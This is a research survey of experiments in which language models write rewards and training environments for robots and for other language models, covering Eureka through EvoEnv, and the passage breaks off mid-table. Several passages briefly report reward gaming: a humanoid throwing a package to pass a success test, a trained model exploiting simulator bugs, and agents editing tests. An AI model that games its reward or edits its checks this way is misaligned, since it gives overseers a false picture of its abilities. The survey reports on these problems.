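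Expert knowledge still helped. On several Dexterity tasks, Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 the human reward as a starting point, which worked better than either the human reward or Eureka alone. In one task, where a pair of hands has to bring a kettle's spout to a bucket, the success rate was 11% with the human reward and 91% with GPT-4's first revision of it. The researchers' explanation is that people usually know which variables matter but are worse at combining them into a reward.

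### What people supplied

People provided the simulator, the task descriptions, the robots' observations and possible actions, the learning algorithm and its settings, and the fitness function. They also designed the search and wrote the advice in the prompt. GPT-4 wrote and revised only the reward code.

The fitness function $F$ did a lot to lower the skill requirement. In each round of Eureka, the language model could write 15 bad reward functions out of 16, because selecting with $F$ found the one that worked. Fitness functions are often very short: the one for the drawer is a single comparison, and the one for a running robot is the distance covered in each step.

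Human decisions also mattered for the paper's main demonstration, a simulated hand that spins a pen. The researchers trained the controller in stages, first to turn the pen to random orientations and then to turn it through a fixed sequence of them. A controller trained on the full trick from the start, with the same GPT-4 reward, never completed a single spin, so the stages the researchers chose were as necessary as the reward.

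### From the simulator to real robots

Eureka's fitness function measures success inside the simulator, where a robot can strain its motors without breaking them. A reward without safety terms can score highest in the search and still produce a controller that fails on a physical robot. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested this on a small four-legged robot in *DrEureka*, and the controller from plain Eureka didn't walk at all.

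DrEureka adds an instruction telling GPT-4 to include reward terms for safe and smooth movement. It also automates domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics during training so that the controller can cope with conditions that aren't known exactly. This requires choosing how much to vary friction, the robot's weight, motor strength and other properties. If the ranges are too narrow, the controller may fail outside the simulator, and if they are too wide, it may never learn.

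DrEureka first takes the controller trained with GPT-4's reward and changes one physical parameter at a time to find the values at which the controller still works. GPT-4 receives these limits, chooses which parameters to vary, and sets a range for each. It wrote 16 such configurations, and the researchers trained controllers with all of them and tested every controller on the real robot.

On a five-metre track in the laboratory, the human-designed configuration reached 1.32 metres per second. The 16 GPT-4 configurations averaged 1.66 and the best reached 1.83, against a target of 2. Across several kinds of ground, the paper reports gains of 34% in speed and 20% in distance. In a second task, a robot hand had 20 seconds to rotate a cube as far as possible. The human design managed 3.24 radians, the GPT-4 average was 4.67 and the best was 9.39, or about 2.9 times the human result. (The paper's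 introduction says "nearly 300% more", which overstates it.)

The averages are fairer to compare, because the researchers could not tell which configuration was best before testing them on the robot. GPT-4 still did better on average, but its cube results varied widely. Its controllers dropped the cube after about 16 seconds on average, while the human-designed one held it for the full 20.

GPT-4 couldn't identify workable physical values by itself, but it was better than chance at choosing among them once simulator tests had set limits. Without the limits, 15 of its 16 walking controllers moved so dangerously that they often triggered the motors' safety cut-off, and the average speed was 0.09 metres per second. Within the limits, GPT-4's ranges gave 1.66 metres per second, compared with 0.98 for ranges chosen at random.

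The team also tried to make the robot walk on top of a yoga ball, a task with no human-designed solution to compare against. People adapted an existing simulator in which the robot plays with a football, although the simulator couldn't model the yoga ball's softness accurately. In the laboratory, the real robot stayed up for about 15 seconds on average, loosely strapped to a person who could catch it. Outdoors, with limits on its speed, it stayed up for more than four minutes.

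### Who decides what counts as success

A one-line fitness function can miss things that people care about. In the first version of *Eureka*, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic training report with a person's written comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. The fitness function measured speed, and the new controller was slower, at 5.58 against 7.53 for the original. But 15 of 20 people preferred its running when they compared videos, and most viewers cared more about a stable, natural gait than about speed.

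Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2025) argue in *REvolve* that Eureka has a chicken-and-egg problem, because anyone who could design a good fitness function could probably design a good reward just as easily. This seems wrong for the drawer, because checking whether it is open is much easier than teaching a robot to open it. The argument is stronger for driving, where people can recognise a good driver but struggle to write down what makes one.

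REvolve uses people's preferences to measure the fitness of its reward functions. Evaluators watch pairs of 30- to 40-second clips and choose the better clip in each pair. An Elo system, like the one that ranks chess players, turns these choices into scores. The evaluators also tick boxes to mark which aspects were good and which needed work, and GPT-4 receives this feedback when it writes the next generation of reward functions.

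Eureka keeps only the best reward from each round, which Hazra and colleagues consider wasteful because a weaker reward may contain a useful part. REvolve instead maintains several groups of rewards, and GPT-4 creates new ones by changing one component of an existing reward or combining the best components of two. REvolve keeps a new reward if it scores at least as well as the average of its group.

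The researchers tested REvolve on driving, humanoid movement and hand manipulation, and report that it considerably outperformed Eureka without using more compute. However, people have to spend time judging the controllers in every generation. This shows a limit on self-improvement, because the author model needed people to tell it what good driving looked like.

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) use a model to judge the robot's behaviour. They criticise Eureka for relying on success rates and numerical statistics, which can look the same for very different behaviour. In one of their tasks, a humanoid must walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact with it and push it to a goal. With Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the package, and the success test counted this as a pass because the package reached the goal.

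One system uses GPT-5, which can interpret images, to split the instruction into subtasks and write a reward with a component for each. After training, GPT-5 examines videos of the controller, scores each subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the score. The system keeps the reward with the highest average score and revises both the subtasks and the code. In one round, GPT-5 detected that a humanoid robot was leaning against a package instead of using its hands. It changed the reward so that moving the package forward counted only while both hands were touching it.

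Lee and colleagues compared the system with Eureka, also running on GPT-5, on 12 tabletop tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark and four whole-body tasks from HumanoidBench. "Follows instruction" in the table is a rating of the controller's behaviour on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Source of the reward | ManiSkill, follows instruction | ManiSkill, success | HumanoidBench, follows instruction | HumanoidBench, success |
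|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Human-written reward | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Success test alone | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for the human-written rewards on HumanoidBench, 0.25 and 0.08, but these are still well below both automated methods. The results in the bottom row address part of the chicken-and-egg objection. Every task had an exact test of success, yet controllers trained on that test alone mostly failed, so whoever wrote the reward still had a lot to do.

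On HumanoidBench, the Reward Design Agent followed instructions better than Eureka but succeeded less often. GPT-4.1 rated how well each system followed instructions by watching videos. The Reward Design Agent had an advantage on this measure because it had selected its rewards using very similar judgements from GPT-5, another OpenAI model that watched videos. The researchers didn't check the ratings against human ones. Their basic criticism is still persuasive, because anyone can see that throwing the package wasn't what the instruction asked for.

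Lee and colleagues also varied the number of candidate rewards per round on two of the harder tasks, plugging in a charger and delivering the package. Success averaged 0.20 with one candidate per round, 0.51 with two, 0.90 with four and 1.00 with eight. GPT-5 is far stronger than the GPT-4 of 2023, but it still relied heavily on trying several ideas. Each candidate requires a full training run, which the paper lists among the method's main limitations.

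### The rest of the environment

A reward is only one of the things people design before a robot can learn. In *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, Park, Margolis and Agrawal use the term environment shaping for every design choice that makes training easier but isn't needed to model the physics of the task. Examples include giving a robot access to its own joint speeds and starting its training on flat ground before introducing stairs. People also choose the form of the robot's actions, the physical conditions to vary, and one or more sample settings to train in. An engineer can't simulate every dishwasher, for example, and has to pick a representative one.

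Park and colleagues argue that shaping the environment, which includes designing the reward, is the main obstacle to training robots on many different tasks. They say most practitioners who want a better controller adjust the environment and leave the learning algorithm alone. Reward design alone often takes weeks, and engineers have to repeat much of the work for each new robot or task. This is a position paper that argues largely from how practitioners work, and it doesn't establish what share of progress comes from shaping. Park's coauthors Margolis and Agrawal have direct experience of the problem, since they helped develop the walking setup that served as DrEureka's human baseline.

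Eureka automates one item on this list, and DrEureka also automates the choice of physical conditions. In both, as in REvolve and the Reward Design Agent, people still chose the observations, the actions and the simulated setting. If Park and colleagues are right that the environment matters more than the algorithm, a model that could do all of this shaping would speed up robotics considerably, even without a better learning algorithm.

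### From robot controllers to language models

The GPT-4 of 2023 could not have directed a research project, but when combined with a search procedure, it wrote reward functions that beat those written by specialists. It also wrote rewards for skills it didn't have, since a language model can't easily control the joints of a robot hand directly. This supports the claim that writing training signal can take less skill than research, and it shows that a model doesn't always need to be able to do a task to write rewards for it. GPT-4 only had to propose plausible things to reward, because the simulator provided the physics and the fitness function checked the results.

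The trained models, however, were small controllers. In Eureka's tasks they took in between 4 and 446 numbers and produced between 1 and 52. A controller trained to spin a pen can't write reward functions. GPT-4, which wrote them, kept the same weights throughout, and only the text in its prompt changed. The experiments made no lasting improvement to the model writing the reward functions, so they provide little evidence about whether such gains would compound.

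Small controllers also take little computing power to train. One Eureka search, with up to 80 training runs, took less than a day on a machine with eight graphics processors. If training a language model on one environment costs $1,000 to $10,000, as the reader's correction to Greenblatt's estimate implied, testing 400 versions would cost between $400,000 and $4 million. Trial runs on smaller models would cost less, but a reward that works for a small model may be too easy for a large one, or the large model may find a way to exploit it. A model that writes rewards or environments for training language models therefore has to get more right without testing it in a training run, or find cheaper ways to detect its mistakes.

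A single comparison can establish that a drawer is open, but no short program measures whether a language model has become better at reasoning or research. Developers can use benchmark scores as a substitute for the fitness function, but a search that tries hundreds of rewards against a benchmark will tend to find some that raise the score without improving the ability, much as Eureka found a reward for throwing the package.

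## Experiments in which one model builds environments to train another

In Eureka, the language model only had to write a reward function, because the robot simulator already existed. A language model learning to do computer work needs files, programs and data to practise on, and needs new ones for almost every task. Several research groups have used a strong language model to write all of this, including the graders, and then trained a smaller language model on it. Testing each environment with a training run would cost too much, so these pipelines generate far more material than they need and discard whatever fails a series of automatic checks.

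### One pipeline from start to finish

*Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that makes command-line tasks for a model without anyone writing or labeling individual tasks. The pipeline randomly combines task categories (such as log analysis or database queries), complexity levels, and scenarios (such as an engineer debugging a server), and a language model turns each combination into a task in three steps. A stronger solver then tests the task.

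The model first writes a request, worded as someone might put it to an AI assistant, and a hidden section with the exact file contents and the expected result. For example, the request might be to find the five network addresses with the most failed logins in a log file and save them to `top.txt`. The hidden section would then contain the log and the five correct addresses.

The model then writes a recipe for a container (an isolated system with the files and software the task needs) and a test of the container's starting state. In this example, the test would check that the log is in place. The pipeline builds the container and runs the test. If it fails, the model receives the error message and has up to three rounds to repair the recipe before the pipeline drops the task.

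The completion tests come next. In the example, they would compare `top.txt` with the hidden addresses. The pipeline runs them before any attempt at the task and requires them to fail, since a test that passes at this point would reward doing nothing.

Finally, OpenAI's o3 attempts each task 16 times, and the pipeline keeps the task if at least one attempt passes. About half of the candidates fail this check, leaving 3,255 tasks. Passing shows that a task is possible, but the check can miss a faulty grader. If two addresses tied for fifth place and the test accepted only one, some of o3's attempts would probably pass by luck.

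The filter also limits how hard the tasks can be, because it discards tasks that are too hard for o3 along with broken ones. Of the tasks that remained, o3 solved roughly half in all 16 attempts. A successor to o3 would learn nothing from tasks it always solves. This limit didn't matter in the experiment because the trained models were much weaker than o3.

Gandhi and colleagues trained three small models with PPO, a score of 1 or 0 per attempt and at most 16 turns. The strongest, a version of Qwen3-8B, had already learned from 15,000 recorded attempts by a larger model, GLM-4.6. The table shows pass rates before and after training on unseen tasks from the same pipeline, on a development set from another project that includes general software engineering, and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark that people wrote:

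| Trained model | Unseen generated tasks | Other project's development set | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0% to 18.2% | 0.0% to 1.0% | 0.0% to 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% to 53.3% | 3.9% to 8.5% | 2.2% to 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, already fine-tuned | 42.6% to 59.0% | 9.7% to 10.2% | 1.1% to 6.7% |

The models became much better at the kind of task the pipeline writes and only slightly better at other tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so each one counts for about 1.1 percentage points. The gain for Qwen2.5-7B equals one extra task, and the largest gain equals about five. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.8%, but with a more elaborate set-up and more turns.

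The best model's failures suggest why so little carried over. In 39% of them, it got stuck repeating the same commands. Many others were on tasks in fields such as cryptanalysis and bioinformatics, where it lacked knowledge that practice with file operations and log management wouldn't supply.

Later terminal pipelines are larger and adjust the difficulty. *SETA* (2026) has over 4,500 environments and makes new ones by modifying old ones, with control over how hard they become. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) traces this approach to POET, a 2019 system that evolved environments together with the agents that learned in them. Unlike a fixed set of 3,255 tasks, a method that adapts can keep pace with the trained model.

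### What the author model starts from

Pipelines differ a good deal in how much existing human work they use. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline, Agent World Model, that starts from the names of 100 popular websites and little else. GPT-5 expands these into 1,000 scenarios, such as an online shop. For each scenario, it writes ten tasks a user might want done, designs a database that could support them, fills it with sample records and writes the tools, which are functions that the trained model can call, for instance to cancel an order. GPT-5 also writes code that compares the database before and after an attempt. When code crashes, the pipeline returns the error to GPT-5, which tries again up to five times.

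The environments average 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code each, and generating them with GPT-5 cost about $57 per 100. Greenblatt's estimate allowed $10,000 for one high-quality environment. Other models found bugs in most of a sample of 100 of the generated environments, so the two figures are for environments of different quality, but they show how cheap a mediocre one has become.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights on 526 of the environments. The 8-billion-weight model rose from 53.8 to 65.9 on BFCLv3, a test of calling software functions correctly. It also rose from 26.4% to 33.5% on τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations, and from 6.7% to 11.2% on MCP-Universe, which uses real online services. The paper gives no error bars for these results. Training the same model on EnvScaler, a rival set of 191 synthetic environments,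 raised its τ²-bench score more, to 39.4%, but lowered its BFCLv3 score to 36.8.

The 4-billion-parameter model got much worse when trained on only ten different environments, but improved substantially with 100 and more with 526. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 26.7 points on the simplest BFCLv3 tasks but only 1.1 on the hardest. That looks more like learning to make routine calls reliably than acquiring a new ability, though scores on the hardest τ²-bench tasks did rise by 4.5 points.

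*Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) describes SWE-Playground, a pipeline in which frontier models create entire software projects for training coding agents. The models propose each project under strict rules, for example that it must run from the command line and can't rely on an existing library for its core work. They then divide the project into tasks, each with a checklist of tests. One agent lays out the files with empty functions, another writes the unit tests, and a third fills in the functions. The pipeline restores the original tests before running them, so an agent gains nothing by editing them. Finished projects can also be used for further tasks, such as having another agent plant a bug for the trained model to find.

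Zhu and colleagues collected 704 recorded attempts from 28 such projects and trained Qwen2.5-Coder models to imitate them, leaving reinforcement learning for later work. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from public code repositories, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 1.8% to 17.0% and the 32-billion-parameter model's from 7.0% to 31.2%. R2E-Gym, which takes its material from real repositories, did slightly better with nearly five times as many attempts. These are the biggest gains of any pipeline here, but they are hard to attribute to the environments, because the student copied a stronger agent step by step and might have learned as much from copying that agent on other programming work.

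*Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2025) presents CodeGym, which turns solved programming problems into training environments. ByteDance's model Seed-1.6-Thinking breaks each solution into small tools and hides the data. In one example, the original problem was to find the number closest to a target in a sorted list. The model being trained is told that the list has five entries and the target is 8, and it must look up positions one at a time until it can answer 9. The existing solution supplies the correct answers, so Seed-1.6-Thinking doesn't have to work them out.

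To check that each environment was solvable, Du and colleagues asked a model to write ten programs that solve it using only its tools. They also dropped any task that Qwen2.5-32B passed more than once in four tries. This left 13,116 environments. After reinforcement learning on them, Qwen2.5-32B's average score on six outside benchmarks rose from 42.3 to 49.6. Without the filters it rose only to 46.2, so filtering nearly doubled the gain.

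Unlike SWE-Playground, this experiment allows a comparison between reinforcement learning and imitation. A copy of the model trained to imitate Seed-1.6-Thinking's successful attempts scored 47.9, so learning from a stronger model's examples produced most of the gain that reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning also produced smaller gains in models that started with higher scores. The 72-billion-parameter model gained 4.1 points, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, gained 2.4, though its score on logic puzzles fell.

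### Does it help to check instead of solve?

ReSyn, by He and colleagues, is the only pipeline here with a direct test of solve-verify asymmetry. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received about 100 topics, such as "graph coloring", and wrote eight puzzle environments for each. Each environment has a generator that produces puzzles at five levels of difficulty and a program that checks answers. Of these environments, 418 passed both a review by a model and a test that the harder levels really were harder.

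He and colleagues compared three ways of supplying the reward when training Qwen2.5-7B. In the first, Claude wrote a program to check the model's answer. In the second, Claude wrote a program to compute the answer, and the reward compared the model's answer with the program's. In the third, Claude worked out the answer by reasoning in words. On Big-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 reasoning tasks, the model scored 65.9 before this training, 75.2 after training with the checking program, 74.9 with the computed answers and 68.8 with the answers reasoned in words.

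Running code beat reasoning in words by a wide margin, but writing a checker was no better than writing a solver. In the paper's example, a puzzle about the lowest-cost path across a grid, the checker finds the best path itself and compares the results. Claude could write a solver for puzzles like this because they have well-known algorithms, which the trained model has to follow without running code. The experiment shows that a model can set puzzles that it couldn't reliably solve without running code. It doesn't tell us much about problems with no known algorithm, where the asymmetry between solving and checking would matter most to a frontier model.

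The Big-Bench Hard result also isn't fully independent of the training material, because a model produced some of the topics after seeing one problem from each of the benchmark's tasks. On Big-Bench Extra Hard, which replaces those tasks with more difficult ones, the score rose from 11.2 to 14.3. Always giving each task's most common answer scores 13.1 on that benchmark.

### Scoring work that no program can check

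All these tasks leave a file, a database or an answer that code can check. For a legal memo or a piece of advice, the author model can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, and a judge model scores each attempt against it.

Suppose the task is to advise a small charity on whether to lease or buy a van. The rubric might give 3 points for comparing the total cost over five years, 2 for noting the lease's mileage limit, 3 for a recommendation that follows from the figures, and 1 for keeping to a page, and subtract 3 for any invented fact. A memo that omits the mileage limit and invents a price, but meets the other criteria, scores 3 + 3 + 1 − 3 = 4 out of 9, for a reward of 0.44.

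Writing that rubric required knowing that leases have mileage limits, but no skill in machine learning. An author that didn't know this would leave the criterion out, and training would then reward memos that ignored the limit to save space. This is another example of the sceptics' point about domain knowledge, and here no failing test would reveal the gap.

Agent World Model offers indirect evidence on how well such judging works, because its final score comes from a judge model. GPT-5 reads the whole attempt together with the results of the database checks and decides whether the task is complete (reward 1), partly complete (0.1) or neither (0). Wang and colleagues defend this on the grounds that checking code is brittle when the environment itself has faults. They also trained models with the judge alone and with the code alone. For the 8-billion model the outcomes were:

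| Source of the reward | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.8 | 26.4% |
| Judge alone | 55.5 | 26.4% |
| Code alone | 60.0 | 29.6% |
| Judge with the code's results | 65.9 | 33.5% |

The judge produced almost no improvement when it was given only the transcript. This is a harsh test of rubrics, because success in these tasks depends on database records that a transcript may not show, whereas a judge grading a memo can read the whole memo. The result still suggests that judges are most useful when they interpret evidence that a program has gathered.

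A model acting as a judge can also give different verdicts on the same attempt. Wang and colleagues had three models mark 100 attempts five times each. GPT-5.1's verdicts flipped 9.2% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 18.0% and those of the open model Qwen3.5 23.7%. The researchers didn't compare the verdicts with a person's, so these figures measure only how consistent the judges were, not how accurate. But the weakest judge was the least consistent, which is one way the quality of the training signal depends on the ability of the model that provides it.

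### Making environments faster

An author model can also improve training by rewriting a slow environment as faster code, without writing any new tasks. In the PokeJAX work, coding agents translated a simulator of Pokémon battles into JAX, a Python library for programs that run in parallel on graphics processors. If the translation is faithful, the model being trained can make many more attempts with the same compute, so a faster environment, like better tasks, makes that compute more useful.

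Translating an existing environment suits a model well because an agent can check the new version against the old one by feeding both the same actions and comparing the results step by step. The agent has to be a good programmer, but it doesn't need to know what makes a task instructive. Errors can remain in rules that the comparison never triggers, such as a rare interaction between two moves, and the trained model may later find and exploit them.

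How much a faster simulator helps depends on how much of the total time the simulation takes. If a small game-playing controller takes 1 millisecond to choose a move and the simulator takes 9 to carry it out, a simulator that runs a thousand times faster makes the whole process almost ten times faster. If a language model takes 2 seconds to write a command and the environment takes 0.2 seconds to run it, the same improvement saves less than a tenth of the time. The large speedups are therefore in games and robotics, except when a language model's environment is itself slow, such as one that takes minutes to build a large program.

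Some researchers have used a language model to simulate the environment's responses, which is slow because every step needs a model call. Wang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5, using the same tasks and tools as in their coded environments, and training was less effective. The 8-billion-parameter model ended at 52.5 on BFCLv3, slightly below its score before training.

### A weaker author and a stronger learner

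In all the pipelines described so far, a large commercial model wrote or checked material for a much weaker open one. *LegoEnv* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reverses this arrangement, and its result is far less impressive.

LegoEnv builds office environments out of reusable applications, data, goals and business rules. The applications come from open-source software, the data from public datasets, and the goals and rules largely from published descriptions of how businesses work. DeepSeek-V4-Flash combines these into an environment with a request, such as paying the invoices a manager has approved, and writes a verifier and a reference solution. The pipeline keeps the environment only if the verifier rejects the starting state and accepts the reference solution. It produced 5,465 environments covering 223 applications.

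The main test was AutomationBench, which has 600 business workflows on simulated applications that LegoEnv doesn't use. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 32.3%. The trained model, Qwen3.8-27B, already scored 37.6% and was also ahead on the paper's two other benchmarks.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B with GRPO on 1,516 environments. In most of these, it had succeeded in one to six of eight earlier attempts, and in 220 it had never succeeded. From step 40 of 252 onward, its score stayed between 38.3% and 41.3% across seven checkpoints, with no upward trend. The training reward kept rising, and the model solved 48 of the 220 environments it had never solved before. The researchers conclude that it kept fitting the training environments after it had learned whatever would transfer.

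The gain isn't significant at the 5% level. The paper's headline figure of 40.3% comes from the step-200 checkpoint, which did better than the original model on 65 tasks and worse on 53. By a rough calculation from these counts, the true change could be anywhere from a loss of about 1.5 points to a gain of about 5.5. Jiang and colleagues made 18 such comparisons between checkpoints and the original model. The trained model did better in 16, but only one comparison was significant at the 5% level, which is about what chance would produce.

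Another reason for caution is that the researchers did only one training run. The gain was larger, at 6.2 points, in an earlier set-up that deleted the model's reasoning between tool calls, because the deletion hurt the untrained model more than the trained one. On MCP-Mark, a benchmark of work with five common software services, the score rose from 73.2% to 77.6%, but this increase is within the spread of repeated evaluations.

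The environments did prove useful for imitation training. Jiang and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B attempt the tasks, kept the attempts that the verifiers accepted, and trained two older models of the same size to imitate them. On AutomationBench, Qwen3.6-27B rose from 16.0% to 32.0% and Qwen3.5-27B from 3.2% to 23.2%. Both learned from a model that was well ahead of them. The contrast with the reinforcement learning result is what one would expect if machine-written environments mainly pass on abilities that some model already has. But the two training methods differ, and Qwen3.8-27B had less room to improve, so the contrast doesn't establish this.

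The experiment also does not establish that the model writing the environments must be stronger than the model learning from them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote graders that a stronger model could learn from, at least within the training environments. A larger and more varied set of environments might have produced more transfer, or the stronger model may have had little left to learn from the office tasks.

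The human-made source material also helped. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on equal amounts of material and found that its score fell from 30.3% to 28.0% when tables invented by a model replaced the real datasets, and to 27.3% when invented goals replaced those from published workflows. Each experiment replaced either the datasets or the goals, but not both, and the applications and rules still came from human sources. These drops therefore don't show how much the score would fall without any human material.

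### The pipelines side by side

The table gives one representative trained model for each pipeline. Except for SWE-Playground, the gains come from reinforcement learning.

| Pipeline | Author model | Trained model | Human inputs | Environments | Held-out gain and its uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals, Gandhi and colleagues | A language model, with o3 as the solvability filter | Qwen3-8B, already fine-tuned | Lists of categories and scenarios | 3,255 tasks | 1.1% to 6.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0; average of five runs, no error bars |
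| Agent World Model, Wang and colleagues | GPT-5 | Qwen3-8B | 100 website names | 1,000, of which 526 used | 53.8 to 65.9 on BFCLv3; no error bars |
| SWE-Playground, Zhu and colleagues | Frontier models and agents | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Rules for project proposals | 28 projects, 704 recorded attempts | 7.0% to 31.2% on SWE-bench Verified, by imitation; no error bars |
| CodeGym, Du and colleagues | Seed-1.6-Thinking | Qwen2.5-32B | Existing programming problems and solutions | 13,116 | 42.3 to 49.6, average of six benchmarks; apparently one training run, no error bars |
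| ReSyn, He and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-7B | About 100 topics, some chosen by hand | 418 | 65.9 ± 0.5 to 75.2 ± 0.5 on Big-Bench Hard |
| LegoEnv, Jiang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Open-source applications, public datasets, published workflows | 1,516 of 5,465 | 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3% on AutomationBench; not significant at the 5% level |

The gains can't be ranked against one another, because the benchmarks and starting points differ. Jiang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training Qwen3.6-27B on 2,229 successful attempts from each of several pipelines, with the same teacher and settings. The model's score on AutomationBench rose from 16.0% to 29.5% with LegoEnv's environments and 21.5% with Agent World Model's, but was 16.8% with EnvScaler's and 15.8% with those of another pipeline, EnvCraft. It therefore learned almost nothing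 that the benchmark measures from the last two sets, although their environments were plausible. Jiang and colleagues also developed LegoEnv, however, and they used Agent World Model's code checks without the judge, a setup that Wang and colleagues consider weaker.

This evidence shows that environments vary widely in value, but the pipelines differ in their author models, designs and human sources all at once. Finding out how much skill an author needs would require changing only the author, and none of these studies does this and then trains a model on the resulting environments. Eureka came closer by trying GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4, but it used a fitness function to pick out the good attempts.

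Wang and colleagues ran their pipeline on 100 scenarios with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3.5, a much smaller open model. Claude's environment code ran successfully 99% of the time, GPT-5's 87% and Qwen3.5's 77%. A judge rated how feasible the tasks were on a scale from 1 to 5, giving Claude's 3.84, GPT-5's 3.99 and Qwen3.5's 3.15, and found bugs in every one of Qwen3.5's environments. GPT-5's ratings are identical to those that Claude gave it elsewhere in the paper, so Claude was apparently the judge and rated its own tasks too.

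Nobody measured how much the difference affects the model trained on these environments. Reinforcement learning tolerates some faulty tasks, and a filter can remove others, so a 23% failure rate might require only a little extra computing. Or the remaining tasks might be duller and teach the model less. Wang and colleagues had already found that 100 environments were enough to improve their 4-billion-parameter model substantially, so training three copies of it, one on each author model's environments, would have tested this with little computing.

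## Experiments in which a model builds environments to train itself

When a model trains on tasks it wrote, the training affects how it writes tasks as well as how it solves them. The model may improve only through extra practice, as it would with anyone's tasks. Its gains compound only if it also gets better at writing tasks. The useful evidence is therefore whether the gains continue over further rounds and whether the trained model writes better training material than it did before.

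### One model that sets and solves puzzles

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model both to write small programming puzzles and to solve them, using Python to check the answers. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and an output. For example, the program might sort a list and return the largest gap between neighbours, so that the input 3, 9, 4 gives the output 5. The model might be given the program and the input and have to predict the output. It might be given the program and the output and have to find an input that fits, in which case 0, 5 would also be correct. Or it might have to write the program from several inputs and outputs and a short description. When the model writes a puzzle, it supplies the program and the inputs and Python computes the outputs, so the model doesn't need to know the answers.

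Training began with a single program that returned its input unchanged. The model then saw a few earlier puzzles each time and had to propose different ones. Python ran each program twice and discarded it if it crashed, gave different outputs or used packages that could damage the system. The model then attempted the puzzles. Its reward for writing a puzzle was 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeeded, or 0 if they all succeeded or all failed. Training updated the same weights for both writing and solving puzzles.

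This training raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter coding model, from 56.6 to 61.6 on three coding benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, although it had practised no mathematics. Its combined score of 50.4 was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected.

However, the starting models had not been through instruction tuning, the standard training that teaches a model to answer questions helpfully. Self-play raised the untuned version of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 39.8 to 46.8 on the same combined measure, about the same as the instruction-tuned version's 46.7. Much of the gain may have come from drawing out abilities the model already had. This would also explain why larger models gained more. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points,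 although the largest started no higher than the middle one.

### EvoEnv: from single puzzles to environments

*Learning to Build the Environment* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) had a model write programs that produce an unlimited supply of questions, whereas a puzzle in Absolute Zero is one question with one answer. Each environment in the system, EvoEnv, is a piece of Python code with separate parts to create a random problem, compute the answer, put the problem into words and score a reply. People supplied ten example environments, including sorting a list, packing a knapsack and finding the critical links in a network. The same model writes new environments in the style of the examples and solves problems drawn from the ones that pass a series of checks.

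Suppose the model writes an environment that asks how many pairs in a list of numbers have a sum divisible by 7. EvoEnv first runs five mechanical checks:

1. The code must be valid Python with the expected parts.
2. It must run on several random problems and difficulty settings.
3. The same random seed must always give the same problem and answer.
4. Different seeds must give different problems.
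5. The scorer must accept the computed answer and reject altered or malformed ones, and the code that reads a reply must not give the hidden answer away.

If the code dropped repeated numbers before counting pairs, and the question didn't mention this, the environment would still pass all five checks, because its scorer would mark the code's wrong answers as correct. So the model then reviews its code three times for differences between the question and the calculation, and EvoEnv rejects the environment if any review finds a likely bug.

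The model then attempts eight new problems, once each. EvoEnv drops the environment if the model gets all or none of them right, which also catches scorers that accept everything or nothing. This test would probably miss the bug with repeated numbers, because the scorer would grade lists without repeats correctly, and the failures on other lists would look like ordinary difficulty. Finally, a separate, fixed model compares the environment's wording and code with those of earlier ones, and EvoEnv rejects near-copies.

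As author, the model earns a reward for passing the mechanical checks, for being different from earlier environments and for hitting the right difficulty. The difficulty reward is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(\hat a - 0.3)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\hat a$ is the share of the eight problems that the model solved and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the reward falls away from the target of 30%. Two correct answers out of eight would come close to the maximum. The verdict of the self-review decides only whether the environment enters the training pool. It doesn't affect the reward, so training doesn't push the model to write code that persuades the reviewer.

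Shi and colleagues audited the self-review on 79 environments that had already passed the mechanical checks. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, found bugs in 35 of them. A single review by the 4-billion-parameter model that wrote the environments caught only 12 of the 35. Rejecting an environment if any of three reviews flagged it caught 30, but also rejected five sound ones. GPT-5.4 labeled the environments in a single pass, so some labels may be wrong. Still, a weak model appears able to find most of its own bugs if it reviews each environment several times and rejects any that a review flags.

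Shi and colleagues trained three models for 100 steps each and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming. They also trained copies on a fixed set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, on the hand-built environments of *RLVE*, and with R-Zero, an earlier method in which a model writes its own questions without a program to check the answers:

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Nemotron-Cascade-8B |
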